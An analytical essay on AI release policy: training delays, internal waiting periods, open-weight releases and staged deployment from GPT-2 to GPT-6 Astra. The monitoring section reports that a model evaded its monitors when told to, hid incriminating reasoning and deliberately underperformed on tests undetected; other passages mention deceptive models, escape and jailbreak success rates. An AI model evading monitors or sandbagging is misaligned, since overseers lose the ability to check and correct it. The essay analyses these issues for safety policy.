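Anthropic is delaying pre-training by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Smaller research projects continue. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to move staff from model development to safety and security and to build restricted computing clusters that make weights harder to steal. It also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

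The 14-day wait begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt and can start as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use, as Business Today reported in *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

Anthropic decided separately to hold releases because it wants better systems for detecting and preventing misuse. Some newspapers confused the two decisions. The headline of HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* gave January as the new release date for the new Claude, but January is only the earliest date on which Anthropic will start to train it.

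*Beware delaying public deployment* would allow Anthropic to hold back some releases because the company has also slowed development and internal use. The paper doesn't specify how much slowing is enough.

Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either. These requirements would address much of the worry about rules that apply only at release.

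### How much time the measures buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He used his group's forecasting model to estimate how far each measure would postpone two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

- A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five.
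- The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone them by about two and four weeks.
- The six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

These are medians from a wide range of outcomes. The figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

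The pre-training delay achieves so little because it happens only once and research on better methods continues during it. When Anthropic starts training in January, it can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. A waiting period, by contrast, recurs with every new model.

If Anthropic holds back its newest models for 60 days, its internal models will gain roughly 43 days' worth of progress while the public's stay the same. This estimate subtracts three days for the later pre-training and the full 14 days for the waiting period, which is generous. If progress is twice as fast as a year ago, those 43 days equal 86 days at the earlier pace. The later internal deployment of one model would reduce this somewhat, but on these numbers the measures fall far short of offsetting a two-month hold.

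Lifland liked the idea of a waiting period and wanted a longer one. He disagreed with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he said little in the essay about international agreements. Lifland expects making them that small to take many years of slower development, and America's lead over China is far shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint slowdown as the central part of the AI Futures Project's wider plan.

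If alignment needs only another year or two of work, Anthropic's approach could be enough, provided its rivals do something similar. If it needs ten years, neither two weeks nor three months per model makes much difference.

Bostrom favours a short pause later, just before full deployment. If the company used its new model for AI research during that pause, it would already have made the decision that *Beware delaying public deployment* treats as most important. The two views are compatible only if the pause also covers internal use.

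### Whether outsiders can check

All of this assumes that Anthropic does what it announced. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. For the 14-day rule, Anthropic also draws the line between research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer, and Amodei did not say that anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of which work used the new model.

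There is some outside evidence of the pre-training delay. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Because a false statement there can have legal consequences, even Tech Trenches believed that some schedule had changed. However, the prospectus isn't evidence that the time was well spent.

Amodei proposes to address the problem of trust by having evaluators work inside the company, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. METR's visit shows that outsiders can learn important things this way, including how fast a company's models are improving. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the commitment, thought the companies were not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property. He also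 asked who would audit the companies' risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed that developers send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if they change. The developer could then use that version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps ten at first and up to ninety later. The auditor would know when the wait began without seeing the weights.

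Developers could continue to train the model during the wait. annawang considered banning training as well, but thought that developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and that better methods would accumulate unused. The auditor could also allow early use in an emergency, for example if another model was already causing damage and only the new one could stop it.

The hash proves which version the developer submitted and when, but someone would still have to inspect the model's usage records to learn what the developer does with it inside its own data centres.

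### Starting the clock at release

According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested starting Amodei's 60-day waiting period only when the company releases the model to the public. Under this rule, a company that kept a model to itself could never use it to build the next one.

Patel accepts that public release is risky, since users may trick a model into helping them do harm. But he considers release much less risky than letting a model build its successor, so he thinks a company should release the model first. If it isn't confident enough to do that, it certainly shouldn't let the model do AI research. He also worries that releases will become so unpopular that companies stop making them for fear of a strong government reaction. Under his rule, a company that withheld a model couldn't use it for AI research either.

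*Beware delaying public deployment* proposed the same order for the models most capable of AI research. It acknowledged that internal use might help a company judge whether a model is aligned, but recommended starting with work where less is at stake than in AI research. A model that would be unacceptably dangerous in any use might be too dangerous even to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

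Patel's rule would make the internal-public gap much less dangerous, because the public would have used each model for two months before it built the next generation. Everyone could also see when the wait began, though not whether the company had secretly started its research early. But competitors would get every model before its own developer could use it for research, which would maximize the drawback that the AI Futures Project author feared most. A company in a hurry to start its research would also have a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready.

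The rule also fails to distinguish the danger of a model pursuing its own goals from the danger of people misusing it. A perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous to release publicly because it would help anyone who asked to make a pathogen, while a small group of vetted researchers might use it with little risk of that kind. Patel's reasoning works well if the concern is the model's own goals, since a model that can't be trusted with ordinary users can't be trusted with research either, but it works much less well if the concern is misuse.

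## The case for holding a dangerous model back

People who would withhold a dangerous model can agree that small steps are usually safer than large ones. They claim that some releases do more harm than waiting would, even if waiting makes a later step larger.

### Releases that nobody can undo

In April 2025 OpenAI announced its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, which it planned to release by the end of June. Sam Altman postponed it in June because researchers had made unexpected progress and needed more time (The Decoder, *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*). In July, the week before the new launch date, he postponed it indefinitely to run more safety tests, and pointed out that OpenAI could not pull the weights back once they were out (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). His colleague Aidan Clark also wrote that the model "can't be deprecated"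 (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

Only the July postponement was strictly a delay, because by then OpenAI had a model it was about to launch. It released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025), about three weeks after the July date.

OpenAI would have learned little from ordinary safety tests, because these examine a model as released, and anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They compared the result with OpenAI's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving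 novices real help in creating known biological threats.

- **Refusals:** The retrained model refused almost no dangerous requests and was as capable as before.
- **Biology:** It scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company rated below High, on every internal test but one, where it led by a point. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.
- **Other open models:** It was generally the strongest in biology. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about three to five points above the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had not retrained the competing models, so the comparison exaggerates its lead.
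- **Hacking:** Extra training barely helped. No model completed the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI concluded in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It did not date the tests behind this conclusion. Some of them probably took place during the delay, because they included a comparison with the Chinese model Kimi K2, which came out in the same week as the July postponement, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*.

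OpenAI also had outsiders review its methods. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. In one case, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated what models could do and reran it on all of them. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

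A small calculation shows why it matters whether a company can reverse a release. Suppose a model brings benefits worth 1 for every month it is available, but has a 5 per cent chance of having a hidden ability that would do harm worth 100. A month of testing would find the ability, if it exists, four times out of five, and the company would then cancel the release.

- If the company publishes the weights at once, the expected harm is 5. Testing first reduces it to 1, which is well worth a month's benefits.
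- If the company runs the model on its own servers and would shut it down after a tenth of the harm, the expected harm of releasing at once is 0.5. Testing first reduces it to 0.1, and saving 0.4 is not worth losing a month's benefits.

The calculation leaves out the benefits the company gives up if it cancels. It also assumes that shutting down the servers stops the harm. A shutdown wouldn't stop the harm if someone had already used the model to get working instructions for a pathogen. For some dangers, then, a model on a company's servers is as hard to take back as one that anyone can download.

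OpenAI treated models it hosted differently from models whose weights it published. On 17 July, while gpt-oss was delayed, it published a safety report on ChatGPT Agent, which it hosted and treated as having High biological capability under its safety framework. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it checked that the model would stay below High even if someone retrained it to cause harm.

Wallace and colleagues also warned that if developers only ask whether a new open model is much more dangerous than existing ones, a series of releases can gradually reach a dangerous level. This is a problem for the case for small steps. Suppose the danger begins at 100 points and the best open model scores 90. Five developers in turn each release a model two points better than the last. Each can truthfully say it made only a small advance, but the fifth model reaches 100, and nobody can withdraw any of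 them.

### Mistakes that teach too late

The case for early release assumes that developers can see what went wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth described when this assumption is wrong. He reasoned that humanity will probably survive if people can solve alignment by trying designs and fixing the faults. If AI does kill everyone, he argued, it will probably be because that method failed, so safety researchers should concentrate on the ways it could fail.

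Two of these were already familiar. A sudden jump in ability would mean that the first design had to be right, and a deceptive AI might behave well only while people were watching. Wentworth thought simpler failures were more likely to occur:

- **People hide the problem.** A manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They stop the software from reporting errors, and customers are worse off than before. Wentworth thought that training an AI on human ratings has the same effect, because it removes the faults that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss.
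- **Nobody asks the right question.** Someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage, and it works. He shares the plans online. It never occurred to him to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb.
- **The harm is slow.** Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly. It also made people less intelligent and more aggressive, but it took decades of use on a large scale for anyone to see this.
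- **People can't measure what they want.** By trial and error, a campaigner can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. The same method will not tell Bob whether he should.

Wentworth was writing about alignment and did not discuss when to release a model. His fusion generator is the best of his examples for withholding one, because the flaw becomes dangerous only once the plans have spread everywhere, when nobody can withdraw them. His dashboard example gives a reason to doubt what developers learn from users. If a company trains away every fault that users report, complaints will fall whether or not the model has become safer. But leaded petrol is nearly as much of a problem for people who favour delay, because holding it back for a few more months of laboratory tests wouldn't have revealed the harm.

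Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, raised a related objection after Altman sent him a draft of OpenAI's 2023 plan. He published his replies as *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*. In the draft, Altman hoped that releasing weaker systems would avoid a situation in which people had only one chance to get it right. Soares expected that situation anyway, because he foresaw a sharp change that had little to do with how gradually OpenAI released its models. Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize" in the published plan. Soares gave no argument for the sharp change in these comments, so they will mostly persuade readers who already expect one.

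Soares also pointed out that developers can learn about a model without releasing it, for example by studying how it works inside. He thought there were many years of such work to do even if AI stopped getting more capable. He compared giving everyone equal access to early AGI to putting a nuclear bomb in every household. He did not object to secrecy if developers were honest about it, and he favoured developers announcing that they would do AGI research in private because they did not trust others to use it wisely.

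If Wentworth and Soares are right, early releases teach developers less about the most dangerous systems than OpenAI hoped, and a company loses less by withholding a model. But withholding it might still not prevent the disaster, because internal use can bring the company to the point where it has only one chance to get things right. Soares wanted developers to stop advancing capabilities, which asks much more of them than withholding a release.

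Max Harms, another alignment researcher, was less sure that learning from mistakes must fail. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), he imagined an extremely careful project that starts with an AI that mostly accepts correction, then improves the AI step by step. He estimated a 25 per cent chance of disaster from a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent from deception and 70 per cent from confusion about what to aim for. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent.

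Harms was only thinking aloud, and he agreed with Wentworth that the project would probably fail, but he didn't think anyone could know that it would. A critic replied in the comments that people who use something easy to observe as evidence of something hidden are usually not measuring what they think they are. Whoever is right, Harms's project gives little support to early release, because it takes place in a closely guarded laboratory where specialists inspect the AI's thoughts and set traps to test its behaviour.

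### How much warning defenders get

Holding back a model that people could misuse also gives defenders time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner called this time an "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do.

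The buffer is limited because, although the most advanced models cost more and more to train, the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Helping a novice to engineer smallpox takes a fixed level of ability, so restricting only the newest models can't contain that danger for long.

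In a 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for keeping dangerous AI out of malicious hands indefinitely. In response, Toner compared this to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny because of the traces of uranium in the soil. Controlling real nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was somewhat enforceable only because they depend on enriched uranium, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also expected the spread of AI to become harder to control as more companies develop it, and they wanted more work on reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

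Toner favoured short delays. She valued the existing practice of keeping the most advanced models private during the months or years before openly available equivalents appear. If people forecast a dangerous ability before it arrives, they can lengthen this buffer by starting it sooner. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

Delaying a release could give defenders time to help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop broader vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. How much the delay helps depends on how long defenders would already have between the first warning and attackers gaining the new ability. Suppose defenders need 18 months to prepare after the first warning, and a company delays a release by six months. The public is exposed in any month when attackers have the ability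 and the defences aren't ready, so the delay can reduce exposure by up to six months, but it makes no difference if defenders already had 18 months.

| Situation | Warning without the delay | Warning with the delay | Months exposed, without and with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders have plenty of warning | 24 months | 30 months | 0, 0 |
| They have slightly too little | 14 months | 20 months | 4, 0 |
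| They have far too little | 6 months | 12 months | 12, 6 |
| They have far too little, and a rival makes the ability widely available two months into the delay | 6 months | 8 months | 12, 10 |
| They have far too little, and the company keeps the ability secret until its release | 6 months | 6 months | 12, 12 |

A six-month delay can prevent six months of exposure or none at all. It does nothing if defenders already had enough time, and it does little if rivals catch up quickly, because attackers can then get the ability elsewhere. The results in the table also depend on the assumption that defenders start work as soon as they are warned, as Anthropic hoped its Project Glasswing partners would do with Mythos.

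Toner did not claim that a buffer would always be enough. Someone might find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking, or several new dangers might arrive within a few years of each other. She also excluded the danger of AI taking over from her argument.

### Whether a larger release has to follow

The claim that delay increases risk assumes that the company eventually releases a much stronger model than the one it withheld. People who favour holding back can reply that the company could instead release the same model later with stronger safeguards, give access to fewer people, or never release it.

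The release of gpt-oss gives this reply some support, because it came out about three weeks late and the delay did not lead to a larger jump in the capabilities available to the public. According to OpenAI, the larger version performed close to o4-mini, which was weaker than the best models the public could already use. But the delay was short and the model was weaker than OpenAI's own products, so this case is limited evidence about longer delays or more capable models.

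Stronger safeguards work best when the company runs the model itself, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. If the weights are open, an attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues also found that halving some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data made no substantial difference to its biology abilities. A developer worried about an open model may therefore have to release a weaker model or none at all.

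Restricting access to a model reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but it also leaves publicly available AI no more capable than before. If the company later releases a much stronger model to everyone, the public still faces a large jump in capability.

Never releasing a model answers the claim only if the company is equally careful with its successors. If OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public for good but released the next model in full, the public would face both advances at once. By Toner's argument, one company also can't keep an ability from the public for ever if it becomes cheap enough for others to reproduce, and the public may first get it from a developer that takes fewer precautions.

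All of this requires restraint from companies that have commercial reasons to release. BGR thought that OpenAI needed an open model because its rivals had them. DeepSeek had released one early in 2025 that sent the American stock market down. Goldman reported that OpenAI also wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" about open models. OpenAI still delayed the release in July, but the delay was short and the tests supported going ahead, so we don't know what it would have done with a bad result.

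Outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether OpenAI had kept to its own standards. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. When a release becomes urgent, a company can change a secret threshold without outsiders noticing.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's 2023 plan to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A promise to hold back future models has the same weakness, because the company gives up little until it has a valuable model to withhold.

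Commercial pressure sometimes also discourages release. If a model speeds up a company's own research enough, the company might earn more by keeping it than by selling it. The company would then find it easy never to release the model, but the danger from internal use that outsiders can't see would grow.

A head start is also wasted if nobody outside the company knows about the danger. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* explains that Toner's buffer begins when somebody first demonstrates a capability. If a company quietly withholds a model, attackers get the new ability later, but defenders also learn about it later. A hospital, for example, won't replace its old software because of a hacking ability it has never heard of.

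The best reply is that a developer can withhold a model and still tell people what it can do. OpenAI published the results of its attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous, but kept the retrained versions to itself and described its methods only in general terms. Many of the defences on Toner's list, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening DNA orders, require a believable warning but no access to the model. Security companies do need access to build new tools with the model, but the developer can give it to them without releasing the model to everyone.

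People may not believe a company's warning about a model it withholds. When Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, Altman accused it of fear-based marketing, and most people had no way to check who was right. Outside reviewers can help, but METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its report to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR wrote that its conclusions had not changed. People would have more reason to trust a warning if outside reviewers could publish their findings without the company's permission.

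## How staged release works and what it needs

Staged release is a compromise between releasing a model early and holding it back. The model gets real use outside the company, which supporters of early release want. Because only a few users have access at first, people who would hold back a dangerous model get time to look for problems before many users can cause them.

Developers can stage a release by model size, users, functions or safeguards. Most staged releases combine these, but OpenAI has relied mainly on each one at different times.

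### Model size: GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to fake news articles, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse.

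At that point OpenAI had no plan for further stages. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May it adopted "staged release", its term for publishing a family of models gradually so that people had time to study each one and judge its effects before the next. It also gave the two largest versions to selected partners before releasing them to the public.

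| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the new version | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some researchers could reproduce the full model themselves |
| May | 355 million | People had found many good uses for the small version, and many groups could already train a model as capable as this one |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2, and readers found its articles almost as convincing as real ones |
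| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found this version only slightly more credible than the last, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Much of this evidence came from partners. In August, OpenAI reported that researchers at Cornell University had shown people news articles, and that in one group 72 per cent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, the average credibility scores out of ten were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. Because the last doubling in size had added so little, OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model.

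Staging let OpenAI measure the difference between neighbouring versions instead of guessing how dangerous the largest would be. But Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small advances also applies here, because the full model scored only 0.19 points higher on credibility than the version before it, but 0.84 points higher than the version two steps earlier.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company had written in August that a usable detector would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent.

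The difference between 95 and 99.9 per cent accuracy matters because people still wrote most text. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 100 of every 10,000 articles and that the detector misclassified 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag 95 articles by GPT-2 and 495 by people, so about five in six flagged articles would be human-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about nine in ten flagged articles would be GPT-2's.

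OpenAI released the full model anyway. Other developers had published larger models since August, and OpenAI wanted to give the field an example of a completed staged release.

Releasing smaller versions first suits models with downloadable weights, because a developer cannot control who uses a downloaded copy or how. But if something goes wrong, the developer can only withhold the next version.

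### The dispute over what GPT-2 showed

In 2025 OpenAI cited GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution", which it attributed to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, disagreed. He said the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He added that none of the caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

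Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the company was setting a standard under which it would "just keep shipping" unless people with concerns had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

OpenAI's statements before 2025 mostly support him. In its February 2019 announcement, the company justified the decision by citing the risks of fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) still presented GPT-2 as a successful staged release, saying it had seen no significant misuse and so felt confident enough to publish the full weights. A year later, the company attributed the same episode to mistaken beliefs.

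Events were less orderly than Brundage's account suggests. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI had revised its stance in May, so the company decided to withhold the model before it worked out the stages. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, has also become warier of acting on imagined future risks. Willison (2024) quoted his warning that using them to justify present policies is a big problem.

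The absence of obvious harm doesn't settle whether a precaution was worth taking. If a danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real, a precaution against it will look unnecessary 19 times out of 20, but it may still have been worth taking. Commenting on OpenAI's account, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it would be disastrous to conclude that the company had looked silly without understanding exactly why its decision was a mistake.

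Nolan also spoke to Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who doubted that OpenAI's future systems would all be similar enough for iterative deployment to work well. If he is right, staging is most useful for the models that differ most from their predecessors and may not be worth the effort for minor updates.

### Users: the GPT-3 interface

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was much more capable, and this time the company did not release the weights. In June 2020 it began letting developers and researchers use the model through a programming interface, which it could open to more people over time. OpenAI wanted the income, but it also argued that it was hard to predict how people would use such a model, so it was safer to be able to change who had access.

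OpenAI learned things from the interface that it had not learned in the laboratory. After about two years, it reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most, and that its existing tests had shortcomings.

The company could also act on what it saw. By 2024 it had worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-linked hackers using two later models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if it had published the models' weights.

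This kind of staging works only while the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days after the launch, which ended the staging early.

### Functions: GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking in the company's safety framework. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

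OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but restricted its hacking abilities. At launch, the public version helped with defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems but blocked requests to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of "alpha testers" got full access to the model's cybersecurity abilities. The group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to extend advanced access next to Daybreak Blue, the tier of its security programme for defenders.

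OpenAI also staged the launch by user group, but only briefly. On 3 September it released Astra to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, who were used to getting new models on launch day, complained. Altman apologised for the "messy rollout", and OpenAI gave paying users one extra reset of their usage limits for each day they waited (Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout*). By 5 September Astra was available to all paying subscribers in OpenAI's work and coding tools, according to 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉"GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱"* (2026).

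OpenAI could have learned very little about harm from a two-day stage. The compensation also shows why a company may be reluctant to make such stages longer, since its best customers expect to get access first and each day of waiting costs the company something.

OpenAI has kept its limits on hacking in place longer. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it said was better than Astra at most cybersecurity tasks. It offered the model first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, a tier for people who attack systems to test them, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

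Restricting a function does not remove the ability from the model. Astra can still write exploits, and OpenAI relies on refusals and other safeguards to stop it from doing so for the public. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone are still not enough, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent. This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches suspicious accounts.

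### Safeguards: one model in several versions

A developer can also offer the same underlying model with stricter safeguards for some people than for others, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. Ordinary users got the default version, while verified security workers in a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber got more useful answers about hacking, with some safeguards still in place. OpenAI also built GPT-5.5-Cyber on the same model for specialised work, and first offered it as a limited preview to people who defend critical infrastructure, according to Neowin.

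OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky. Two people can therefore ask Astra the same question and get different answers, depending on what OpenAI knows about them.

This lets a developer loosen its safeguards gradually without training a new model, and tighten them again if something goes wrong. The weak point is the identity check, because a thief who takes over a trusted account gets the trusted version. OpenAI therefore added stricter requirements for identity and account security for GPT-6 Cyber.

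### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

Releasing a model in stages does little good if the developer can't see what happens at each stage. OpenAI couldn't see what people did with downloaded copies of GPT-2. It looked for public signs of misuse and admitted it couldn't be aware of every threat, so its finding of no strong evidence of misuse is weaker than it sounds.

OpenAI could see far more with Astra because automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions whenever an outside customer has it use tools, and they can stop a task that looks unauthorised. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test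 without being caught. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor, but a developer that relies on monitoring needs it most when a model is trying to hide something.

The developer also needs to decide beforehand what would make it stop the release. In May 2019 OpenAI listed what it had considered before releasing the second version of GPT-2, including how easy each size was to use, how soon others might copy it and how much demand there was for good uses, but it did not say how much weight it gave any of these. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the latest version, could change its plan to release the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November, although partners had by then trained GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda and the detector was still far less accurate than OpenAI had wanted.

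This may well have been the right decision. If OpenAI had promised in August not to release the full model until detectors were 99.9 per cent accurate, it would have had to withhold the model despite having found no strong evidence of misuse. A rule written in advance can turn out to be a bad one, but a company without a rule can find a reason to continue whatever the results are. A developer would do better to publish its stopping rule and, if it later decides the rule was wrong, explain why publicly.

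### Reversible access and long enough stages

Stopping a staged release achieves more if the developer can also withdraw what it has already released. Each stage makes withdrawal harder, even when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can cut off a few hundred testers without much trouble, but it will need a very good reason to switch off a model that thousands of businesses have built products on. This is a reason to keep the early stages small.

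Each stage also has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. Suppose a fault takes six weeks to become visible, and a company opens its model to 1,000 people, then to 10,000 two weeks later, and to a million two weeks after that. By the time the first testers report the harm in week six, a million people will have been using the model for two weeks. With eight-week stages, the company would have heard from the first 1,000 before letting anyone else in.

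*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* found no standard length for a stage, but noted that serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. GPT-2's stages lasted about three months each, which was long enough for OpenAI's partners to run surveys and experiments, but probably too short to see whether easily produced AI text was changing politics or the press.

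### How many testers a stage needs

A stage with few users can miss a rare fault even if the stage lasts a long time. Suppose each user independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering a serious fault. The chance that at least one of *n* users encounters it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Users | Chance that at least one meets the fault |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
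| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a company with 1,000 testers will probably miss it. The company needs about 30,000 testers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. As a rough rule, the number of testers needed for a 95 per cent chance is three divided by the probability of the fault. By the same rule, if 1,000 testers find nothing, the company can be fairly confident only that a given fault affects fewer than about three users in 1,000. Among a million users, it could still affect about 3,000 people.

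Staging can prevent a lot of harm if the first group is large enough. If a fault harms about one user in 10,000, releasing the model to a million people at once harms about 100 of them. If the company instead starts with 30,000 people and stops to repair the fault as soon as that stage reveals it, the expected number of people harmed in that stage is three. There is also a 5 per cent chance that the first stage reveals nothing and about 97 people are harmed later, which raises the expected total to about eight.

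A staged release still harms the three victims in its first stage. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts can expose the world to harmful abilities before developers have fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". His objection is weaker if the first users are volunteers who know they are testing something dangerous, but a hacking tool or a pathogen can also harm people who never used the model.

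The calculation also assumes that the company notices every fault a user meets. If users report only one fault in ten, the company needs 300,000 users for the same 95 per cent. If the fault occurs in particular uses of a model rather than for particular users, 1,000 people who each use the model 30 times as much as average are as likely to meet the fault as 30,000 average users.

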